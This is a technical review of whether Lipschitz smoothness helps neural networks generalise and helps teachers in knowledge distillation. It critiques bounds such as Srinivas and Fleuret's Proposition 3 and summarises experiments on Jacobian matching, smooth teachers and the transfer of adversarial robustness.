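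The evidence is mixed for networks trained on the same correct labels. Khromov and Singh's results for convolutional networks support a link between smoothness and generalisation. As the networks became wider, the test loss rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern known as double descent, and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant followed a similar curve. The peak was near the size at which a network can only just fit its training set, which may explain both curves.

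Other comparisons contradict the idea that smoother networks generalise better. In Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, training on more examples increased the Lipschitz bound, although more data normally improves generalisation. A network that fits more examples has to separate images that are closer together. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues, adversarial training made the estimated local constant about sixteen times smaller, but the generalisation gap on clean images grew from 6 to 16 points. The smoother of two networks can therefore have the larger gap, though this result doesn't prove that smoothness widened it.

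A gradient penalty is a more direct test, since it acts on smoothness itself. Finlay and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the average size of the loss gradient, and in some cases a second penalty on the largest gradient in each batch. They then measured the gradients of the loss on the test images:

| Penalty on average gradient | Penalty on largest gradient | Test error (%) | Average gradient | Largest gradient |
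|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.07 | 1.90 | 85.2 |
| 0.01 | None | 3.58 | 0.59 | 32.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.13 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.37 | 1.19 | 32.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.98 | 1.02 | 18.5 |

A mild penalty on the average gradient lowered the test error by half a percentage point, or about 50 of the 10,000 test images, which could partly be chance. The second penalty reduced the largest gradient by a further factor of almost eight, but the test error returned to about its original level. Between the first and third rows, the largest gradient, which is the closest measurement here to a Lipschitz constant, fell by a factor of 21 with almost no change in test error. Stronger penalties made the networks less accurate. Their average gradients were also larger than with the mild penalties, perhaps because the loss tends to be steep at images that a network gets wrong.

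On CIFAR-100, none of the penalised networks did better than the unpenalised one. The unpenalised network had a test error of 21.24%, compared with 21.73% for the smoothest network, whose largest gradient was less than a third as large. In Srinivas and Fleuret's smaller CIFAR-100 networks, the weakest Jacobian-norm penalty improved clean accuracy slightly, and stronger penalties reduced it. Weight decay and dropout improved clean accuracy more, but both made the networks more sensitive to noise.

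These experiments support the claim that some smoothing can help a network that would otherwise overfit, especially if some of its training labels are wrong. This is a weaker claim than that of Luo and colleagues, who describe Lipschitz continuity as governing generalisation. In an artificial example by Finlay and colleagues, 10% of the labels were incorrect, and the penalised function corrected them because it couldn't change fast enough to fit each isolated error. On standard image datasets, where most labels are correct, the gain in test accuracy is small, and too much smoothing prevents the network from fitting even the correct labels.

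## Why would a smooth teacher transfer better?

A student that imitates a teacher on one set of images should also imitate it fairly well on similar images if both networks are smooth. Srinivas and Fleuret expressed this idea as an inequality and inferred from it that smooth teachers should do well in transfer learning. The inequality is correct, but it supports the inference only weakly, because it limits how far student and teacher can differ on the teacher's training data and doesn't concern accuracy on the new task. Their experiments tested a related method, Jacobian matching, but didn't compare a smooth teacher with a less smooth one.

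### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Classic distillation compares student and teacher only at the training images. Two functions can agree closely there and still have very different slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026) had to account for this in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* when they analysed replacing a slow image generator with a faster, distilled one. Their error bound for gradients needs separate limits on the differences in outputs and in Jacobians, and they note that neither limit follows from existing convergence results.

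Jacobian matching adds a training term that makes the student's Jacobian equal the teacher's. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that ordinary distillation on noisy images does nearly the same thing. Let $f$ be the student, $g$ the teacher and $u = f - g$ their difference, and add the same Gaussian noise $\xi$ to the input of both networks. Bishop's calculation, with $u$ in place of the network's output and zero as the target, then gives

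$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\xi) - g(x+\xi)\|^2 \;\approx\; \|f(x)-g(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J_f(x) - J_g(x)\|_F^2 .$$

where $J_f$ and $J_g$ are the Jacobians of the two networks. The second-derivative term that this leaves out is less of a problem here than in training on labels. It is proportional to $u(x)$, and a teacher's outputs contain no label noise, so it disappears wherever the student matches the teacher. It can still matter early in training, or if the student is too small to match the teacher at all.

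Both networks must receive the same noise for the student to learn the teacher's slope. Suppose that their outputs agree at some image, where the teacher's slope is 3 and the student's is 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, shared noise adds $0.01 \times (1-3)^2 = 0.04$ to the loss, which falls to zero if the student's slope rises to 3. If only the student's input is noisy, the added loss is $0.01 \times 1^2$, which is smallest when the student's slope is zero. Independent noise for the two networks adds $0.01 \times (1^2 + 3^2)$. The teacher's part of this sum is fixed, so the loss is again smallest when the student's slope is zero. Noise that isn't shared therefore amounts to a penalty on the student's Jacobian norm.

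In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) report a similar effect from random cropping. They distilled a 152-layer network into a 50-layer one and compared several ways of cropping the images. Only students given exactly the same crop as the teacher reached the best accuracy across their four smaller datasets. When the teacher's outputs were computed once and reused, the student reached a lower training loss but generalised worse. A crop changes an image far too much for the expansion above to apply, so these results support the general principle but not the formula.

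Computing the Jacobians is the main obstacle. For one CIFAR-100 image, the matrix has 100 rows of 3,072 entries, so Srinivas and Fleuret use only one row, as they do for the Jacobian-norm penalty. A year earlier, in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017), Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues had proposed matching only the gradient of $v^\top f$, where $v$ is a random direction in output space, redrawn at each step. Even this can take too much computation for language tasks with large vocabularies, according to *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023).

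Knowing a function's slopes reduces the number of examples needed to determine it. Four values determine a cubic polynomial, but two are enough if the slopes at those points are also known. Czarnecki and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce seven standard test functions, and matching slopes lowered the test error on six of them, most clearly when there was little data. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small bumps. With few examples, the slope at a training point was a poor guide to the function's shape further away.

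Czarnecki and colleagues stress that their method copies the original function's smoothness rather than imposing its own. A student trained this way on a steep teacher should also become steep, so the benefits of Jacobian matching aren't evidence that smooth teachers are better. Researchers still use the method to pass on a teacher's sensitivity to its inputs. For example, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) trains a network that plans for distant goals to match the derivatives of a teacher that plans for nearby ones.

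### Distillation with few images

Srinivas and Fleuret tested Jacobian matching on CIFAR-100. Their teacher was a 9-layer network trained on the full dataset, with a test accuracy of 64.78%. The student had four layers and saw between one and 500 images per class, where 500 is the whole training set. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| What the student matched | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
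|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5.69 | 13.9 | 20.03 | 37.6 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels, outputs and Jacobians | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |
| Outputs | 10.73 | 28.56 | 33.6 | 45.73 | 50.15 | 56.59 |
| Outputs and Jacobians | 13.09 | 33.31 | 38.16 | 47.79 | 50.06 | 51.33 |

For a student that also learned from labels and the teacher's outputs, Jacobian matching raised accuracy by 6.4 points with five images per class and by 1.5 points with 100. With all 500, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, or by 5.3 points without labels. A gradient with 3,072 entries can partly make up for missing images, but it adds less when the student already has many images nearby. A four-layer student may also be unable to match both the outputs and the slopes of a nine-layer teacher, so the extra term competes with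 the rest of the loss. Each term had a weight of 0 or 1 in these experiments, and a smaller weight for the Jacobian term might have avoided the drop in accuracy.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also supports the link between close imitation and accuracy when data are scarce. On small datasets, the students that agreed more with their teacher on test data gained more from distillation. Complete agreement wasn't necessary, and no student reached it.

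### Learning without Forgetting

In these experiments, the student learned from images like the ones its teacher had trained on. In transfer learning, the teacher's training images (the source data) differ from the images of the new task (the target data). In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) developed a method for using a teacher when only the target data are available.

Their aim was to teach an existing network a new task without losing the old one. They first run the original network on every image of the new task and record its probabilities for the old classes. For a photograph of a bird, these might be the probabilities of 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then add outputs for the new classes, train these alone for a while, and finally train the whole network on the loss

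$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{old}} .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{new}}$ is the log-loss on the new labels, and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ measures how far the network's probabilities for the old classes have moved from the recorded ones. Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, Li and Hoiem take the square root of each probability and rescale each set to sum to 1. This gives small probabilities more influence. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The exact choice of loss made little difference.

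Srinivas and Fleuret used the same loss structure for a student whose architecture differed from the teacher's. The student had two sets of outputs, one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one for 67 kinds of indoor scene. It was trained only on the scene photographs, learning the scene outputs from labels and the ImageNet outputs from the teacher.

The teacher's outputs on these photographs could be noisy or wrong, because it never trained on them and many may show nothing that has an ImageNet label. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that imitating the teacher is still worthwhile because it approximates distillation on ImageNet itself.

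### From target images to source images

Their argument is an inequality, Proposition 3 in their paper. Let $\rho(x)$ be the mismatch between student and teacher at an image $x$, for example $\|f(x) - g(x)\|$, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\rho$. Write $D_s$ for the set of source images and $D_t$ for the set of target images. Every source image has a nearest target image, and $H$ is the largest of these nearest distances:

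$$H = \max_{x \in D_s}\,\min_{x' \in D_t}\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The proposition is then

$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \rho(x) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in D_t} \rho(x') + K H .$$

For the proof, take any source image $x$ and let $x'$ be the target image nearest to it. The Lipschitz condition gives

$$\rho(x) \le \rho(x') + K\|x - x'\| .$$

The mismatch $\rho(x')$ is at most the largest mismatch on the target data, and the distance is at most $H$. The bound therefore holds for every source image, and so for their average. Xu and Mannor's proof is similar in that it also uses smoothness to bound the loss at one point using the loss at a nearby point. Srinivas and Fleuret note that replacing the source data with test images and the target data with training images gives a generalisation bound for distillation.

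If the mismatch is $\|f(x) - g(x)\|$, the constants of the two networks limit $K$. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the student's output by at most $L_f\|x-x'\|$ and the teacher's by at most $L_g\|x-x'\|$. In the worst case these changes point in opposite directions, so

$$K \le L_f + L_g .$$

Suppose $L_f = 3$, $L_g = 2$ and $H = 0.5$, and the student never differs from the teacher by more than 0.1 on the target data. Then the mismatch on the source data is at most $0.1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 2.6$. A smoother teacher with $L_g = 1$ would lower this bound to 2.1. With squared error, which Srinivas and Fleuret use for distillation, $K$ also grows with the size of the mismatch, and is at most $2B(L_f + L_g)$ if the mismatch never exceeds $B$.

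For real image classifiers, the bound is far too loose to be useful. Two ImageNet inputs that differ by 0.01 in every value are 3.9 apart. With ResNet18 as the teacher, whose constant is at least about 279, $(L_f + L_g)H$ would exceed 1,000 at that distance even if the student's Lipschitz constant were zero. The first term can also be large, because Learning without Forgetting reduces the average mismatch on the target data, while the bound uses the maximum, which a single badly matched photograph can determine.

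Srinivas and Fleuret suggest tightening the bound by leaving out irrelevant source images. If the target data are photographs of flowers, one can compare them with only the flower images in ImageNet. This makes $H$ smaller, but the bound then covers imitation only on flowers.

### How much the teacher's smoothness matters

In Proposition 3, $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the mismatch between teacher and student, so the student's smoothness matters as much as the teacher's. If the teacher has a constant of zero but the student is very steep, the two can agree on every target image and differ greatly between those images.

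A steep teacher can also have a small $K$. If the teacher is $g(x) = 10x$ and the student is $f(x) = 10x + 0.1$, the mismatch is 0.1 everywhere, so $K$ is zero even though both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the teacher is the smoother $g(x) = x$ and the student is $f(x) = -x$, the mismatch is $2|x|$ and $K$ is 2. On a convex domain, $K$ is at most the largest spectral norm of $J_f - J_g$, which is small when the two Jacobians are close. The proposition is therefore a better argument for Jacobian matching than for smooth teachers.

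A smooth teacher may still help indirectly. If the student also tends to be smooth, because of its design or because it imitates the teacher, then $L_f + L_g$ is small and their outputs can't move far apart between images. But this depends on how the student trains, which the proposition doesn't address.

The bound also doesn't account for the teacher's accuracy. A teacher that gives the same scores to every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and a student can match it perfectly on both datasets, so the bound is zero even though the student has learned nothing useful. Scaling down the scores of a good teacher and its student also lowers the bound without improving either network. Comparing teachers by this bound therefore makes sense only when they are equally accurate and their scores have the same scale.

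Measuring distance by the teacher's features, as Srinivas and Fleuret suggest, doesn't solve these problems. The proof allows any distance between images, including $\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the teacher's feature vector. $H$ is then small if the teacher's features for source and target images are close together. But dividing all the features by ten makes $H$ ten times smaller and $K$, which is now the change in mismatch per unit of feature distance, ten times larger, so $KH$ stays the same. And if the teacher gives two different images identical features, their distance is zero, so no finite $K$ exists unless the mismatch is the same at both images. It may not be, because the student works from pixels and not from the teacher's features, so its outputs for two such images may differ.

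### Does distance between datasets matter?

The distance term $KH$ does fit one pattern in Li and Hoiem's results. They trained AlexNet on a large dataset, either ImageNet or Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of place), and then taught it a new task. VOC contains everyday objects, Scenes contains indoor scenes, and CUB contains 200 species of bird. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the old task, in percentage points:

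| Old task | New task | Learning without Forgetting | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VOC | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | Scenes | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | CUB | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Places365 | Scenes | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Places365 | VOC | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Places365 | CUB | 3.8 | 8.4 |

The network forgot least when the new images resembled the old ones, and most when it moved from photographs to handwritten digits. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that new images may be a poor sample of the old task, so the method depends on visual similarity. But the distance between the datasets can't fully explain the forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no imitation, shows almost the same ranking, probably because an unfamiliar task requires larger changes to the weights. Even when Li and Hoiem trained on the old and new data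 together, Places365 accuracy fell by 1.5 points after adding CUB.

A large $H$ makes the bound useless, but imitation can still work across a wide gap between datasets. Kulkarni, Patil and Karande (2017), in *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images*, distilled a teacher for handwritten digits using CIFAR photographs, and the student learned surprisingly well. The complexity of the images mattered, which suggests that varied inputs can reveal much of a teacher's function even if none of them resembles its training data. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that distillation on ImageNet also made students agree more with their teachers on altered images that neither network had trained on. For images reduced to edges, agreement in one pair of networks rose from 12% to at least 30% with some methods. However, *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021)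 assumes that distillation may fail if the gap between datasets is huge, and assembles more suitable training images from out-of-domain ones.

### Adding noisy images

Srinivas and Fleuret add a corollary to Proposition 3. Adding target images can't increase $H$, because it can't increase the distance from any source image to its nearest target image. They use this to justify adding noisy copies of the target images, and therefore Jacobian matching.

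The corollary covers only the distance term. The mismatch term may grow, because its maximum now includes the noisy images, and the student may match the teacher less well on those. In the example above, the bound was $0.1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 2.6$. If noisy copies reduce $H$ to 0.45 but include one with a mismatch of 0.4, the bound becomes $0.4 + 5 \times 0.45 = 2.65$. Training on the noisy copies should reduce their mismatch, but the corollary doesn't guarantee that the bound falls.

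Random noise also barely reduces $H$ in pixel space. Suppose a source image is 10 away from the nearest target image and both have 3,072 values. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.5 and is nearly perpendicular to the line between the two images, so a typical noisy copy of the target image is about 11.4 from the source image, further than the original. Even with the best choice of $\sigma$, about 0.013, the closest of some 30,000 noisy copies would be only about 0.026 closer than the original. Matching Jacobians can help in a different way, by reducing the slope of the mismatch around the target images, but this makes little difference for a source image far from all of them.

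### Imitation and accuracy

Proposition 3 limits the mismatch on the source data, so it is more relevant to forgetting than to transfer. If a student behaves like its teacher on ImageNet, it should classify ImageNet about as well. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar result for language models. It measures the change in a model's answers by the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a task scores every answer between 0 and 1, fine-tuning changes the expected score by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the average divergence from the original model on that task's own inputs. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.2.

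Learning without Forgetting can measure the change only on new data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that measuring the change there was enough to predict forgetting. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone in many ways. A curve based on how far the fine-tuned network diverged from the original on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%.

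Later results were less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the loss of other skills. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each comparison included only six models. Proposition 3 is consistent with these differences, since the same mismatch on new data allows more change on old data if $K$ or $H$ is larger.

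Extending the argument from source data to accuracy on the target task requires the further assumption that whatever makes the student a good ImageNet classifier also helps it recognise scenes. This is plausible for related tasks, and Li and Hoiem saw some evidence for it. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new task in most of their comparisons, for example by 1.7 points when a network trained on Places365 learned to recognise indoor scenes. They attribute this to imitation acting as a regulariser. When the same network learned to recognise birds, fine-tuning was a point better.

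### From ImageNet to indoor scenes

Srinivas and Fleuret tested transfer on indoor photographs from the MIT Scenes dataset. When they tried to match the Jacobians of the outputs, training couldn't reduce the Jacobian mismatch at all. They therefore matched attention maps from an earlier layer. At each position in the image, an attention map contains the sum of the squared features over all channels. They averaged the map over small windows, took the largest value $a$, and compared its gradients in the two networks:

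$$\left\|\frac{\nabla a_f(x)}{\|\nabla a_f(x)\|} - \frac{\nabla a_g(x)}{\|\nabla a_g(x)\|}\right\|^2 .$$

This loss divides each gradient by its length, so only the direction counts. If the teacher's gradient were ten times longer, the loss would be the same. The student learns which pixels the teacher is sensitive to, but not how sensitive it is, so this version of Jacobian matching doesn't directly pass on the teacher's smoothness.

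The test accuracies, in per cent and averaged over two runs, were as follows for different numbers of images per class:

| Training of the student | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 11.64 | 20.30 | 35.19 | 46.38 | 59.33 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 17.08 | 27.13 | 45.08 | 55.22 | 65.22 |
| The same, with Jacobians | 17.88 | 28.25 | 45.26 | 56.49 | 66.04 |
| Learning without Forgetting, with attention maps | 16.53 | 28.35 | 46.01 | 57.80 | 67.24 |
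| The same, with Jacobians | 18.02 | 29.25 | 47.31 | 58.35 | 67.31 |
| Student pretrained on ImageNet | 25.93 | 43.81 | 57.65 | 64.18 | 71.42 |

Imitating the teacher's outputs raised accuracy on the full data by 5.9 points, and Jacobian matching added another 0.8. Jacobian matching helped in all ten comparisons, but never by more than 1.5 points, and by only 0.07 with attention maps and the full data. A student of the same design that had itself been trained on ImageNet did much better than any of the students that imitated the teacher, beating the best of them by more than 14 points with ten images per class.

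The choice of layer also mattered in a separate comparison with ten images per class. Matching at the shallowest layer worked best, giving an accuracy of 22.4%, though it reduced the Jacobian mismatch by only 26% during training. Matching at the deepest layer reduced the mismatch by 1% and gave an accuracy of 20.0%, about the same as training with labels alone.

The CIFAR-100 and MIT Scenes experiments each used a single teacher, so neither varied the teacher's smoothness. Testing the prediction would require training the same student from several teachers with equal accuracy and the same score scale but different Lipschitz constants.

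## Do students learn more from smooth teachers?

Teachers trained with a smoothness penalty tend to produce somewhat better students, although the penalty usually makes the teachers less accurate. The experiments behind this finding don't compare teachers that differ only in smoothness, and in most of them teacher and student learn from the same data, so they don't directly test the prediction about transfer. Robustness can also pass from teacher to student, but matching the teacher's outputs on clean images is often not enough to transfer it.

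### Smoothness and class probabilities

A teacher's outputs can show a student which classes resemble each other. If a teacher gives a photograph of a van a probability of 0.7 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck", the student learns more than it would from the label alone. But a large network can fit its training labels almost exactly, and then its outputs on those images add little to the labels. *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training for Knowledge Distillation* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2022) argues that a teacher can learn the true class probabilities of its training images if its feature extractor (the layers before the final classifier) is smooth.

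They treat an image as a set of patches, each showing one named feature, such as a wheel or an eye. Every feature has its own class probabilities, and the probabilities for an image are a geometric average of those of its features. Suppose first that the extractor responds to every wheel in the same way. The network must then make the same prediction for all wheels, so it can't memorise the label of each image separately. If 70 of 100 training images with a wheel are labelled "car" and 30 are labelled "truck", the log-loss is lowest when the network gives the wheel a probability of 0.7 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck".

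Real wheels differ in appearance. If the extractor has Lipschitz constant $L$ across patches that show the same feature, two wheels at distance $d$ get features at most $Ld$ apart, and the predictions for them stay close. For a fixed level of confidence, and up to constants and logarithms, the teacher's outputs $f(x)$ then differ from the true probabilities $p(x)$ by at most

$$\|f(x) - p(x)\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{KM}{NV}} + \frac{M}{V} + L\nu + \Gamma .$$

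Here $K$ is the number of classes, $M$ the number of patches per image, $N$ the number of images and $V$ the number of different features. The symbol $\nu$ is the variation in how a single feature looks, and $\Gamma$ is the largest change in the extractor's output when a patch is rotated, mirrored or resized. Only the term $L\nu$ depends on the Lipschitz constant.

The proof requires a network that processes each patch separately, which ordinary convolutional networks don't do. It also assumes that the network with the lowest training loss has a smooth extractor, and Dong and colleagues don't establish whether training would find such a network. This smoothness condition is weaker than global smoothness because it covers only patches that show the same feature, so the extractor may still change abruptly between a patch showing a wheel and one showing an eye.

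### What the penalty did for students

To test the idea, Dong and colleagues trained teachers with a penalty on the sum of their layers' Lipschitz constants, measured in the 1-norm. They combined it with a consistency penalty, which keeps the teacher's output for each image close to the average of its earlier outputs for that image. Random cropping and mirroring alter the image from one pass to the next, so this penalty reduces $\Gamma$. The table gives the students' test accuracy in per cent, with the teacher's own accuracy in brackets. The first three rows are for CIFAR-100 and the last for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

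| Teacher and student | No penalty | Lipschitz penalty | Consistency penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-40-2, WideResNet-40-1 | 73.73 (76.38) | 74.34 (74.30) | 73.81 (76.71) | 74.35 (74.95) |
| WideResNet-40-2, WideResNet-16-2 | 74.87 (76.38) | 75.20 (74.30) | 75.21 (76.71) | 75.39 (74.95) |
| ResNet-32x4, ShuffleNetV2 | 74.86 (79.22) | 76.52 (77.73) | 76.23 (80.01) | 77.24 (78.49) |
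| ResNet34, ResNet18 | 66.19 (64.94) | 66.39 (64.36) | 66.48 (64.26) | 66.83 (64.88) |

The Lipschitz penalty alone raised the students' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The two smallest gains are no larger than the variation between runs. On the full ImageNet, both penalties together raised a student's accuracy from 71.30% to 71.45%, apparently in a single run.

The Lipschitz penalty made every teacher in the table less accurate, by up to two points, so better teacher accuracy can't explain these gains. On Tiny-ImageNet, strengthening the penalty kept lowering the teacher's accuracy, while the student's rose and then levelled off. The penalised teachers were also easier to imitate. With both penalties, the student's and teacher's predictions matched on 80.4% of test images for the ShuffleNet pair, up from 76.6%, and agreement rose by about two points for the other pairs.

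Calibration is harder to rule out as an explanation. With both penalties, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.113 to 0.057 for the WideResNet teacher and from 0.083 to 0.037 for ResNet-32x4. Some of this improvement remained after Dong and colleagues rescaled each teacher's scores with the best temperature, so smaller scores don't account for all of it. Their theory also predicts that smooth teachers help by providing better probabilities. But a student might benefit just as much from a steep teacher with equally good probabilities, and the consistency penalty alone helped about as much as the Lipschitz penalty in two of the four pairs. Separating the effects of calibration and smoothness would require teachers with the same calibration and different Lipschitz constants.

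### When the student is a formula

In a regression task, the teacher outputs a single number, so there are no class probabilities to calibrate. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) distilled small networks into readable formulas. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 100 units. A genetic algorithm searched for a formula, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, that matched the teacher's predictions on the training inputs.

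Such a formula can't fit a function with many sharp changes. Dhar and colleagues therefore trained some teachers with a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm at the training points and others with a penalty on the sum of the layers' spectral norms. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Over 20 datasets, with 50 runs each, the students' $R^2$ rose by an average of 0.053 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 with the spectral-norm penalty.

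The average gain overstates the typical gain, because three datasets, on cholesterol, football players and Swedish municipalities, account for more than half of the total gain from the Jacobian penalty. The median gains for the two penalties were about 0.03 and 0.02. Still, the average student score improved on all 20 datasets with each penalty, which would be very unlikely if the penalties made no difference and the comparison were fair.

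However, the comparison may have favoured the penalised teachers. Dhar and colleagues tried eight strengths for each penalty and kept the model that performed best on the training data, while the ordinary teacher had no strength to tune. The search for formulas is partly random, so the best of several attempts can beat a single attempt even if the penalty has no effect. Giving the ordinary teacher eight attempts would have removed this advantage.

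A teacher can also be too smooth. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the ordinary teacher had an $R^2$ of 0.771 and an average Jacobian norm of 34.9. A Jacobian penalty of strength 0.1 lowered these to 0.628 and 0.71, and a spectral-norm penalty of strength 1 lowered them to 0.278 and 0.05. A formula fitted directly to the data reached an $R^2$ of 0.427, so it would do better than a student that copied this last teacher perfectly. The best strength depends on the dataset and presumably on the student, since a more flexible student could copy a steeper teacher.

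### The same function with different features

Properties other than smoothness also make a teacher easy to learn from. In *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs*, Hong, Mao and colleagues studied students trained to reproduce, from noisy images, the features that a teacher computes from the clean versions. In one experiment, the teacher had 20,000 hidden ReLU units, and the student had to match the sums of groups of these units instead of each unit separately.

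Changing the group size didn't change the teacher's overall function, so its accuracy and the Lipschitz constant of its output stayed the same. Yet larger groups gave the student a higher test error, unless the student had very few training examples. Hong and colleagues attribute this to complexity. The output of a single ReLU unit has one kink, while a sum of many units is more complicated and takes more examples to learn. Grouping does change the features that the student copies, and may change their smoothness, but the smoothness of the teacher's output can't explain the difference.

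The amount of clean data used to train the teacher also mattered. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues gave an 18-layer student 320 noisy images per class and measured how many clean images the teacher needed to reduce the student's error by at least 4%, relative to training without a teacher. The number rose from 200 per class with noise of 0.1 to 800 with noise of 0.5. Studies that compare teachers by smoothness should therefore also keep the teachers' training data the same.

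### Copying the teacher's constant

In *Lipschitz Continuity Guided Knowledge Distillation*, Shang, Duan and colleagues (2021) claim instead that a student learns more if its Lipschitz constant is close to the teacher's. They estimate the spectral norm of each block of layers in both networks and penalise the squared difference, with more weight on later blocks. If the teacher is less smooth than the student, this penalty makes the student less smooth.

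They tested seven pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, and their method had a lower error rate than each of the eight other distillation methods in every pair. Its error was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary distillation, and 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than that of the best other method. Jacobian matching beat ordinary distillation in only three of the seven pairs, which is consistent with Srinivas and Fleuret's own finding that its benefit disappears when the student can use the full dataset.

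Too much weight on the penalty reduced or erased the gain. For a 28-layer teacher and a 16-layer student, the error was 21.69% without the penalty, 20.33% at the best weight and 21.87% at twice that weight. At that higher weight, three other teacher-student pairs lost between a third and a half of their gain.

It is doubtful, though, that the method matches Lipschitz constants. Shang and colleagues don't compute a block's spectral norm from its weights. They take the features that enter the block for a batch of images as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the features that leave it as the columns of $Y$. Their estimate is the largest eigenvalue of

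$$(X^\top Y)^\top (X^\top Y).$$

The derivation assumes that the features of different images are nearly perpendicular. After a ReLU all features are non-negative, so two images have perpendicular features only if they have no active unit in common. The estimate can also be zero when the block stretches its input. If the batch contains one image with features $(1, 0)$ and the block turns them into $(0, 10)$, then $X^\top Y = 0$, although the block stretches this input tenfold. The gains in accuracy may be real, but they support matching this statistic, which can differ greatly from the Lipschitz constant. They also don't show whether a smooth teacher is better than a steep one, because each comparison uses a single teacher.

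### Does robustness pass to the student?

Adversarially trained networks tend to be smoother than ordinary ones, so using them as teachers is another way to test whether a teacher's smoothness affects its students. A student that matched a robust teacher on every input an attacker could use would be equally robust. But ordinary distillation matches the two only on the training images, so it can't guarantee this.

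Results differ on whether ordinary distillation passes a teacher's robustness on to its student. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student can inherit much of a teacher's robustness from clean images alone. They got better results by also training the student on adversarially perturbed images, with the teacher's outputs as targets. These students were clearly more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same design. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and adds a term that aligns the input gradients of student and teacher. Under certain assumptions, the student is then provably at least as robust as its teacher.

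Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, prove a bound that shows what the student has to match. With high probability, its error rate under attack on new images is at most

$$2A + \frac{8}{\gamma}\,D$$

plus terms for the sample size and for the complexity of classifiers built on the teacher's features. Here $A$ is the student's average loss on perturbed training images, where the loss is one minus the probability of the correct class, and $\gamma$ is the temperature used to compute that probability. The term $D$ compares the student's outputs with those of the best classifier built on the teacher's features. For each training image it takes the largest difference within the attacker's reach, so a student that agrees with the teacher only on clean images can still have a large $D$. The bound is loose. If the student gives the correct class an average probability of 0.5 on perturbed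 training images, $2A$ is already 1, and the bound is useless.

Finding the worst perturbations takes many extra gradient computations, so Awais and colleagues replace them with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images with labels averaged in the same way. They prove that the mixup loss is an upper bound on the adversarial loss for two classes, under further assumptions. Their student also matches the teacher's channel maps. For each channel of a layer, this means taking the largest value over all positions in the image and then rescaling the resulting list of values to length 1. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, a 34-layer network reached these accuracies, in per cent:

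| Training | Clean | 100-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs only | 89.38 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Outputs and channel maps | 91.17 | 49.53 | 47.38 |
| Outputs and channel maps, with mixup | 90.76 | 56.65 | 53.93 |
| TRADES, without a teacher | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |

The first student learned from a robust teacher to classify clean images well, but gained almost none of the teacher's robustness. Training a student to match the teacher's internal features fixed this. That student was about as robust as a TRADES network and almost six percentage points more accurate on clean images. It was not trained on adversarial examples, although its teacher was.

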